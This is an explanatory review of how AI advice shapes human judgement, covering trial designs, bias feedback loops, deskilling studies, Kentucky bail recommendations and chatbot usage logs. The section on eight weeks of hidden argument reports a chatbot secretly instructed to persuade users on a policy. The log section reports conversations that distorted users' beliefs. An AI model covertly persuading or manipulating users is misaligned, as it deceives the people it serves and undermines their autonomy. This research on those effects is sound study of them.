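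The signs of the two effects can help a firm choose a remedy. If the AI harms decisions at first and habituation improves them, people could practise with it before using it on real cases. If it helps at first and the benefit fades, the firm could offer regular retraining, or show the advice only where people tend to find it useful. The signs don't show why the benefit fades, because accepting all the advice and ignoring all of it can produce the same loss. Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews to find out.

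Habituation can change how often people defer to the AI and in which cases. Suppose newcomers let it change 16 decisions in every 100, of which 12 become right and 4 become wrong, a net gain of 8 points. After 99 projects, they let it change 30 in every 100, almost twice as many, but 15 become right and 15 become wrong, so there is no net gain.

Habituation may explain only part of a change in the global effect over time, because the immediate effect can also change. Suppose that on the first project analysts are right 60% of the time without the AI and 75% with it, so the global effect is 15 points. By the hundredth project, the global effect is zero. Practice has raised accuracy without the AI to 70%, leaving less room for the AI to improve it, so the immediate effect has dropped from 15 points to 8. This drop accounts for 7 points of the 15-point fall in the global effect, and habituation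 accounts for the other 8.

### Staggered starts and stops

To estimate all four effects, researchers need people with all four histories. Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design, which randomly gives each person a schedule. An ordinary stepped-wedge trial staggers only the starts, while this one also staggers the stops. With three rounds of decisions, there are six schedules:

| Schedule | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
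|---|---|---|---|
| Always | AI | AI | AI |
| Never | No AI | No AI | No AI |
| Start in round 2 | No AI | AI | AI |
| Start in round 3 | No AI | No AI | AI |
| Stop in round 2 | AI | No AI | No AI |
| Stop in round 3 | AI | AI | No AI |

In round 3, the global effect is the "always" group's result minus the "never" group's. The immediate effect is "start in round 3" minus "never", habituation is "always" minus "start in round 3", and the skilling effect is "stop in round 3" minus "never". Estimates for earlier rounds can also use people whose schedule has not yet changed. In round 2, for instance, those due to stop in round 3 have the same history as the "always" group.

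The estimates are unbiased if one person's use of the AI doesn't affect colleagues and present decisions don't depend on future access. If doctors in a hospital discuss the tool with each other, researchers may have to randomise whole sites. The framework also assumes a fixed algorithm that recommends one option. A chatbot writes free text, responds to the user's prompts and may adapt to the user, so the four effects apply to chatbot studies only by analogy.

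### What simpler designs get wrong

Researchers who want only the global effect can randomly assign each person to have the AI either always or never. This design uses everyone's data and is more precise than the double wedge, but it doesn't measure the other three effects.

Randomising each decision is riskier. Wang and Baiocchi derive the bias this causes under three patterns of behaviour. In growing automation bias, people agree with the AI more as they use it more. In alert fatigue, they agree less as they see it make mistakes. In gradual calibration, they learn to agree more when it is right and less when it is wrong.

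The table applies their formulas for a long trial to invented numbers. The AI is right 80% of the time, appears in half the cases, and raises agreement by 10 points on first exposure. In the first pattern, constant use adds another 20 points of agreement. In the second, agreement would fall by 20 points if every past recommendation had been wrong, and by proportionately less if fewer were. In the third, constant use raises agreement with right advice by 20 points and lowers agreement with wrong advice by 20.

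| Pattern | True global effect on right decisions | Estimate from randomising each decision | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing automation bias | 18.0 points | 12.0 points | −6.0 |
| Alert fatigue | 3.6 points | 4.8 points | +1.2 |
| Gradual calibration | 26.0 points | 16.0 points | −10.0 |

The errors arise because people in the trial get only half the exposure they would get in full use. In the first row, automation bias improves decisions because, in the model, the AI is usually right and people without it agree with its wrong recommendations as often as with its right ones. Competent analysts would agree with the right ones more often, so the size of the errors is only illustrative.

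The double wedge removes this bias but is less precise, because each estimate uses only some of the participants, and people differ from one another. Wang and Baiocchi simulated the total error of both designs, from bias and chance combined. Under growing automation bias, the double wedge came closer to the true global effect only with at least 175 decision-makers when constant use added 20 points of agreement, 833 when it added 10, and 3,678 when it added 5. Under strong alert fatigue, it needed more than 5,800 decision-makers to do so. Under equally strong calibration, it did better at every sample size they tried.

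Most trials are much smaller. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice published between January 2023 and June 2026, and the median trial had 89 decision-makers, each making 28 decisions. In a trial of that size, the biased design may often come closer to the global effect, but it can't separate the other three effects without further assumptions.

Only 51 of the 274 trials (18.6%) examined whether the effect changed with repeated exposure or lingered afterwards, though every trial gave some people the AI more than once. The count is approximate because an AI research tool, Elicit, found and screened the papers, and Wang changed its answer on this point for 36 trials when she checked its work by hand.

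### When the AI's bias becomes the person's own

Glickman and Sharot (2024) looked for carry-over in a series of experiments with 1,401 people, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. In the first experiment, 50 people glanced at sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time.

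The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it answered "sad" 65% of the time. The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent. In the extreme case, if labels are random except that 53% are "sad", the best guess is always "sad", and a network trained on such labels gave that answer every time. When the labels were accurate apart from a 3% bias, the network's bias was also 3%.

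For each of 300 sets, a new group of 50 people then gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and decided whether to change their own. The relevant measure is the first answer, which people gave before seeing the AI's answer for that set and so could not have copied. The share of "sad" first answers was 49.9% before people used the AI, and it rose from 50.7% in the first block with the AI to 61.4% in the last.

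This is close to a skilling effect, because people made these judgements before seeing advice on the current case but after receiving it on earlier ones. However, they knew the AI's answer was coming, so they had not lost access to the AI. Their answers were also compared with their own earlier answers and with those of people who had a human partner, but not with those of people who had no partner.

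Glickman and Sharot varied the source of the answers and what they told participants about it, to separate the AI's bias from people's view of AI. The table gives averages over all 300 sets.

| Real source | Stated source | Rise in "sad" first answers | Changed answer after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 points | 32.7% |
| AI | Human | 3.9 points | 16.8% |
| Humans | AI | 2.5 points | 31.8% |
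| Humans | Human | 0.9 points (not significant) | 11.3% |

The label had the larger effect on whether people changed their answers immediately. Averaged over the two real sources, calling the source an AI raised the rate of changed answers by 18 points, while answers that really came from the AI raised it by 3. The real source had the larger effect on the bias people carried into their next initial answers, about 3.5 points compared with 2 for the label. The label's average effect on this bias was not statistically significant, though it grew over time. An experiment that counted only changed answers would therefore have missed most of the effect of the AI's content.

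The "real source" comparison does not show that people learn more readily from machines. The human partners answered "sad" only about 55% of the time, and less consistently than the AI, so a person who answered "sad" as often and as consistently as the AI might have had the same effect. Each row also used a separate group of 50 people, and differences between the groups may explain some of the gaps.

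Repeated exposure can improve judgement too. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. After they worked with an accurate algorithm, their own average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. It fell less after they worked with an algorithm whose errors were random. After they worked with one that overestimated by 25 points, their estimates drifted upwards by about 2 points. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the researchers measured equal influence from both.

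A third experiment used the image generator Stable Diffusion, which showed white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing these pictures, people picked a white man as most likely to be a financial manager 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. The rate fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.3%, among people who saw abstract patterns instead.

Glickman and Sharot call the process a feedback loop because biased people train a more biased AI, which makes other people more biased. They did not train a second AI on those people's answers, so it is unknown how far the bias would grow over many rounds. They also did not test how long the bias lasts after people stop using the AI.

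### Eight weeks of hidden argument

A laboratory session lasts an hour at most, and people in it have to attend to the AI. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied longer and freer use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use it. After giving the voters four weeks to get used to the chatbot, they randomly split them into three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups had the ordinary chatbot, and at the end, people in one of these groups each had a single conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view.

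| | Hidden argument over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| How often the subject came up | In 3.4% of conversations, and never for 40% of people | Throughout |
| Words naming the policy, per conversation (median) | 54 | 212 |
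| When people gave their opinion | Often days or weeks after the last argument | Straight afterwards |

Comparing the hidden-argument group with the ordinary users gives the global effect of the hidden instruction, because one group had it throughout and the other never did. The effect of the open conversation is an immediate effect, because the people in it had met no such argument from the chatbot before. Subtracting one effect from the other does not give habituation, because the two treatments differ in every row of the table. Estimating habituation would have required another group whose chatbot received the hidden instruction only at the very end.

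For the same reason, the tenfold difference does not show that hiding or repeating an argument weakens it. Part of the difference arises because the intended argument rarely came up. Being in the hidden-argument group raised the share of people who heard it at least once by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected nobody else, its average effect on the people it reached was about 0.034 / 0.51 = 0.07 standard deviations, which is still only a fifth of 0.36. Much of the rest could be because the arguments were short and the survey came later. Among people who had an opening for the argument in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated shift was 0.099. This suggests that the effect fades, but the chatbot may have influenced who had such an opening.

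Velez and colleagues found little sign that the effect built up, with no clear growth across weekly surveys. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest (1.87 compared with 0.78), but their opinions shifted no further. Both numbers are small, so the results don't show what daily argument would do.

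The experiment is a good measure of the effect of a policy that a company could adopt, and its conditions were closer to ordinary use than a survey's. But the researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week, and after five weeks they added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The hidden instruction also had a commercial drawback, since users whose chatbot had it were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

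### After the AI is gone

Studies that withdraw the AI come closest to measuring the skilling effect. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Some participants could ask GPT-5 for the answers as they worked through a series of problems, but the researchers removed it without warning for the last three. The other participants worked alone throughout.

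| Problems | Solved: AI removed | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: AI removed | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could reach three by copying its answers. The analysis kept 97% of the people with the AI and only 74% of those without it, so the group without the AI lost its weakest members. The second experiment screened people before any of them had the AI and lost similar shares of both groups, so its gap of 6 points is the better estimate for fractions.

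These are negative skilling effects, but such effects can appear without anyone losing an ability. The people who worked alone had just practised on up to 12 problems, and those with the AI may simply have missed that practice. They may also have been less motivated. Nobody earned more for right answers and there was no penalty for skipping, so people who had grown used to instant answers may not have thought the effort worthwhile. Liu and colleagues tested people only in the minutes after the AI was removed, when annoyance at losing it would be greatest.

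In the second experiment, participants who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% of those who had asked for hints. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this difference does not establish that hints are safer. Those who said they had not used it solved 89%, compared with 77% of the group that never had it, although both groups had done the same problems unaided. Leaving the AI unused is very unlikely to have improved their skill with fractions, so the gap probably reflects differences between the people in each group, or chance.

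*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that people improve less when AI help replaces some of their practice. In the study, 124 people solved logic puzzles that required putting six objects in order. For 20 minutes, one group worked alone, while two other groups could spend points to have an AI reveal an object's position. Each reveal took more points in one of these groups than in the other. Everyone then worked alone. Compared with their speed before the 20 minutes, people who never had the AI placed 1.95 more objects correctly per minute. The increase was 1.66 for the group that had to spend more points per reveal and 1.32 for the group that could spend fewer.

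All three groups improved, so the skilling effect of the cheap AI (1.32 − 1.95 = −0.63) means that people offered it learned more slowly, not that they lost skill. The evidence for this effect is weak (one-sided p-value between 0.05 and 0.10). It is also the effect of being offered the AI, not of using it, since 33 of the 82 people who could use it never did. Wu and colleagues found that people who spent a larger share of their time thinking before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests made no difference. As with the hints, nobody was assigned to think for longer, so those who did may have improved more because they were keener to learn.

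A longer study has a different gap in its design. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged some items alone, discussed the same items with an AI and judged them again, and then judged new items alone. The discussions raised accuracy by an average of 21 points, but accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first.

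That fall is not a skilling effect, because everyone had the AI. Without a group that never used it, we can't tell whether people would have become less careful over three 40-minute sessions anyway. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people had used the AI that day, fell by only 6.8 points, which was not statistically significant. Rani and colleagues suggest that some of the larger fall reflects tiredness or dependence that sets in during a session and wears off before the next.

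The gain from the discussions is ambiguous too. It rose from 22.4 points in the first session to 26.1 in the last, which could mean that the AI became more useful or that people became worse at working alone. In the first session, the gain is an immediate effect, apart from any benefit of a second look. In the last, it compares people who have the AI with the same people working alone after weeks of using it, so it equals the global effect minus the skilling effect. In the invented example, experienced users are right 70% of the time with the AI and 64% without it. Switching it off would seem to show that it adds 6 points, even though these users would have been right 70% of the time had they never used it.

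## What can be learned outside controlled experiments?

Many organisations give an AI system to everybody at once, or let people choose whether to use it. Access is then not randomly assigned, so researchers look for some other reason why some people made decisions with the AI and similar people made them without it. Four designs are common, and each relies on an assumption in place of random assignment.

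| Design | What researchers compare | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Change of rule | The change in decisions the rule covers and the change in decisions it doesn't | Without the rule, both would have changed by the same amount |
| Score cut-off | Cases just below and just above the cut-off | Nothing else that affects the decision jumps at the cut-off |
| Staggered adoption | Groups that have the AI and groups still waiting for it | The order of adoption is unrelated to how decisions would have changed anyway |
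| Offer of access | People who received an offer and people who did not | The offer is as good as random, affects decisions only through use, and puts nobody off using the AI |

Suppose the firm gives its AI to one office in January and to another in July. Between December and June, the share of projects halted rises from 30% to 50% in the first office and from 30% to 35% in the second. The estimated effect is 20 − 5 = 15 percentage points. This estimate is wrong if the first office got the AI early because its projects were already going badly.

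Another error can arise after July if researchers use the first office as the comparison for the second. Suppose the AI raises halting by 15 points in the second office, while analysts in the first come to rely on it more and their halting rises by another 5 points. The comparison would then give an estimated effect of only 10 points. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing new users only with offices that don't have the AI yet.

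### Offers that some people ignore

Suppose the firm offers the AI to a random half of its analysts. Half of those with an offer use it, as do 10% of the others, who find their own way to it. The offer therefore raises use by 40 percentage points. It also raises the share who halt the project by 8 points. If the offer works only through use, all 8 points come from the 40 analysts in every 100 whom it moved to use the AI:

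Effect for compliers = effect of the offer on judgements / effect of the offer on use = 8 / 0.40 = 20 points

Compliers are people who use the AI if they are offered it and don't use it otherwise. The 20-point estimate applies only to them, not to the 10 in every 100 who use the AI anyway or the 50 who never do, so the firm can't assume the same effect if it makes the AI compulsory. The estimate is also wrong if the offer itself changes the halting rate. If the email announcing the AI reminds analysts of past failures and by itself adds 2 points to the rate, the effect of using the AI is (8 − 2) / 0.40 = 15 points, not 20.

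In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly chose which outpatient bookings at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, came with a link to a medical chatbot. Patients used the chatbot before 17.1% of the visits booked with a link. The researchers compared 11,666 visits with and without the link.

| Share of visits with | Average | Effect of the offer | Effect for compliers |
|---|---|---|---|
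| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 points | −27 points |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 points | +16 points |

Only the patients had the chatbot, but the doctors made these decisions. Both changes match the chatbot's advice, which included a caution in 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine and recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. The effects were concentrated among doctors who said they were open to what patients had learned elsewhere. This suggests that patients asked for different things, but doctors may also have ordered tests to protect themselves against better-informed patients.

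The estimates for compliers are less certain than those for the offer, because the hospital's message encouraging patients to use the chatbot might have affected prescribing even among those who never used it. Suppose the link and the message lowered prescribing by 1 point among this 83% of patients, perhaps by prompting them to look up their symptoms elsewhere. The effect of use would be about (4.6 − 0.83) / 0.171 = 22 points instead of 27. Users were also younger than patients who ignored the offer, and more likely to be male and employed, so the patients who ignored it might have responded differently to the chatbot.

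Chen and colleagues tested whether doctors carried the effect over to other patients. They randomly assigned a third of the doctors to see no patients who had been offered the chatbot. Patients without an offer received similar treatment from both groups of doctors. But among the remaining doctors, patients had used the chatbot before only about 9% of visits in the study, so heavier use could still change how doctors practise.

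### A change of rule in Kentucky

Judges often receive an official recommendation along with a risk score, as in Dane County, so comparing decisions made with and without the score measures the combined effect of both. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates the two effects using a period when Kentucky added recommendations to a score that judges already had.

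Kentucky has used such assessments since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. The version Albright studied was a checklist that gave each defendant up to 24 points for the risk of missing court or being arrested again. Court officers told judges by phone whether the risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24), but not the number of points. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, while the scoring stayed the same.

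The recommendation depended on the cutoff the state chose as well as on the score. About 90% of cases were rated low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants without money bail. To match that rate, the state would have had to set the cutoff at 4 points instead of 14.

Albright tests two theories. The first is that a recommendation only conveys information about risk, in which case it should change nothing, because judges already had that information. The second is that it also makes mistakes less damaging to the judge, since she can share the blame if she followed it. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 20% chance that a defendant will offend if released and puts the damage to her reputation at 10 units. The expected loss from release is 2. If the expected loss from money bail is 1.5, she sets bail. If a recommendation to release cuts the damage from 10 units to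 6, the expected loss from release falls to 1.2 and she releases the defendant, although her prediction has not changed.

The data cover about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. After the law, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points more for low- and moderate-risk defendants than for high-risk defendants, from a starting rate of 31%. This comparison assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. Albright found no sign that they were already diverging, but had less than three months of data from before the law to check.

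The cut-off gives a second estimate. After the law, release without money bail was 12.7 percentage points more common for scores just below 14 than for scores just above. The label also changed from "moderate" to "high" at the cut-off, and prior felony convictions became more common. But both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points attributable to the recommendation, about 40% of the 16% release rate for cases with a score of 14. This is smaller than the 15-point estimate partly because it covers only borderline cases.

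The main threat to both estimates is that the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Some of the effect may therefore come from judges hearing the level for the first time. To estimate how many did, Albright uses the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already used the level in 7.9/9.9 = 80% of cases. For the other 20%, the law added the label as well as the recommendation:

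Effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.20 × effect of the label

The label's effect can be at most 6.5 / 0.80 = 8.1 points, since it can't explain more than the whole gap before the law. The recommendation's effect is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of roughly 30% to 40%.

That range depends on the 80% being exact, but the 80% comes from two noisy estimates. If judges had used the level in only half of cases, the label's effect could be as large as 13 points, and the recommendation's effect could be 6.2 − 0.5 × 13 = −0.3 points. A further check that doesn't depend on the 80% looks at minor offences by people with no risk factors. In these cases the label gave judges almost no new information, but release without money bail still rose by about 15 points, from 66%.

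The law was about 150 pages long, and other parts of it could have affected bail. Albright excluded offences for which the law directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests. The results suggest that the recommendation had an effect beyond the information in the score, but they don't establish that judges felt safer from blame. Judges who departed from the recommendation had to give a reason, if only a few words, and some may have felt bound by the legislature's wishes. In the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright describes the mechanism more broadly, as recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions". Advice from a chatbot isn't backed by a legislature and may offer less protection from blame.

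### What usage logs record

Companies that run chatbots have records of what millions of people asked and what the AI replied. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to rate 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, or in which the person left moral judgements or important personal decisions to the AI. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

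About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle. Software conversations made up about 40% of use, and under 1% of them had that potential. In the flagged conversations, people often asked what to do or say, accepted the AI's wording without changes and came back for the next step, and they rarely pushed back.

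Logs are good evidence of how often people defer to an AI and on what subjects, but they don't record the judgement each person would have made without it. Suppose 1,000 people ask an AI whether to leave a partner, and 600 leave. The logs would be the same whether 550 of them would have left anyway, in which case the AI raised the number by 50, or only 300 would have, in which case it raised the number by 300. People who never asked are a poor comparison, because those who ask are probably already thinking of leaving.

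This is why Sharma and colleagues mainly measure the potential for harm. They also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, someone appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018%, someone appeared to have acted against their own values. Some people sent messages the AI had drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". This regret is some evidence that they would have acted differently without the AI, though people may also blame the AI for a message that went badly.

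Sharma and colleagues think the figures for actual harm are probably too low, since many people never return to report regret. Errors in the ratings could instead make figures too high. More than 95% of the system's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. If the system wrongly rated 1 harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076% rated severe.

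Changes over time are even harder to interpret. Among conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't explain the whole increase. But the people giving ratings may have changed, or they may have had fewer technical failures to complain about. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 500 are complaints about failures. If better models reduce the complaints to 100, only 600 rated conversations remain, and the same 20 make up 3.3% of them instead of 2%.

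Logs are more informative when researchers can combine them with random assignment. In the hospital study's logs, the chatbot brought up medication in 59% of its replies, although patients mentioned it in only 11% of their messages. Because researchers offered the chatbot to patients at random, they could also compare those who received the offer with those who did not.

### Other models and other people

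An estimate that is accurate for the people and AI system in a study may not apply to the people and systems of the following year. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about this problem. Human uplift studies measure how much access to an AI improves people's performance on a task, usually in a randomised trial. The median study the practitioners discussed had 110 participants.

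An AI can change during a trial. One interviewee reported that the same model had begun refusing more requests since the team planned its study. Suppose an AI raises people's scores by 20 points before an update and by 10 points afterwards, and half the participants take part in each period. The trial's estimate will be 15 points, which is not the effect of either version. Using a fixed version would solve this, but researchers often need the developer's help to get one.

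The comparison group changes too. Suppose people score 50 with ordinary software and 70 with an AI. A year later, ordinary software includes AI features, and people score 62 with it and 74 with the dedicated AI. The measured effect has fallen from 20 points to 12, although the AI has improved.

Participants who are supposed to work without AI may use it secretly. If a quarter of them do, and gain as much from it as those allowed to use it, a 20-point effect will look like 15 points. Researchers who know the share can recover the true effect by dividing 15 by 0.75, but participants have a reason to hide that they broke the rules. Some interviewees suggested letting them admit it afterwards without penalty.

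Skill also varies between users. Suppose an AI adds 15 points for experienced users and 5 for novices. A trial in which 20% of users are experienced will find an average gain of 7 points. If 80% of users later become experienced, the average gain would be 13 points, provided they benefit as much as today's experienced users. Trials may also use substitutes for the people researchers want to study. One team recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much.

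The interviews show which problems researchers have met, but not how often or how much these problems distort results. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company. Interviewees saw a trade-off between short, controlled tasks, which keep the groups separate, and longer, more realistic ones, in which participants can more easily share what they learn or use a forbidden AI.

### Higher stakes, and tasks that make the AI wrong

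People may be more careful when a decision matters. In Marcoccia and colleagues' second experiment on "I don't know" answers, small payments reduced the AI's effect on confidence (p = 0.006) but did not significantly change its effect on accuracy. The data are compatible with payment making the effect on accuracy up to 4 points worse or up to 7 points better. Participants had at most 60 cents at stake, so the experiment can't show how a doctor or a judge would respond.

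Real money makes a choice more realistic, but the result still depends on what the adviser recommends. In the charity experiment by Maier and colleagues, donations were similar after advice from an AI and from a person. The AI and human advisers differed in how often they justified their recommendations, but the average amounts they named did not differ detectably (p = 0.81). An AI that pushed for a much larger donation might have had a different effect.

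Many experiments also use questions that the AI gets wrong, because errors would otherwise be too rare to study in detail. If an AI is right 95% of the time, 100 people answering 20 questions each will see wrong advice only about 100 times. But such experiments measure the harm when the AI is wrong, while ordinary use mixes wrong advice with right.

If wrong advice lowers accuracy by 20 points and right advice raises it by 40, an AI that is right 90% of the time raises accuracy by 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 20 = 34 points on average. It lowers accuracy overall only if it is right less than a third of the time. This calculation assumes that people respond to each piece of advice in the same way however often the AI is right, and that the AI's errors in the experiment resemble those it makes in ordinary use. If errors in ordinary use occur mainly on questions where people can't spot them, an experiment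 with obvious errors will understate the harm.

### How much results vary between tasks

A meta-analysis combines results from many experiments and measures how much those results differ. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) collected 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The differences below are in standard deviations, so if analysts' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a difference of +0.53 is 5.3 points.

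| People with AI compared with | Results | Average difference (95% interval) | Same team's 2024 analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 1,955 | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) | +0.64 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | 171 | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) | −0.23 |

The 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI and almost entirely different studies, so the same pattern appears in two largely separate sets of evidence. However, these are differences in performance, not in how much the AI changed people's judgements.

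The second row may slightly exaggerate the shortfall. If people and the AI are equally good, whichever scores higher in a small experiment will look better than it is. With 50 observations each, using the higher score as the benchmark raises the benchmark by about 0.08 standard deviations on average. The row also covers fewer than a tenth of the results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone.

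About 93% of the variation among results in each row reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling error, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular task. People gained more from the AI when it was better than they were, which was mostly the case in tasks where they chose between options. In creative tasks, people and AI performed more alike. Online crowdworkers, whom researchers often recruit for such experiments, benefited less than other participants.

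Gains were also larger when people and the AI did different parts of the work, and when the AI explained its answers. Nobody randomised these features across the 420 papers, so experiments with explanations may also have had better AI systems or more suitable tasks. The used-car experiment did randomise explanations, and they raised accuracy by only about 3 points.

The average gain over people alone could be too high. Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers in English, and the pattern of results suggests that small studies may report larger gains. The researchers checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, so errors in the extracted numbers could also have affected the averages.
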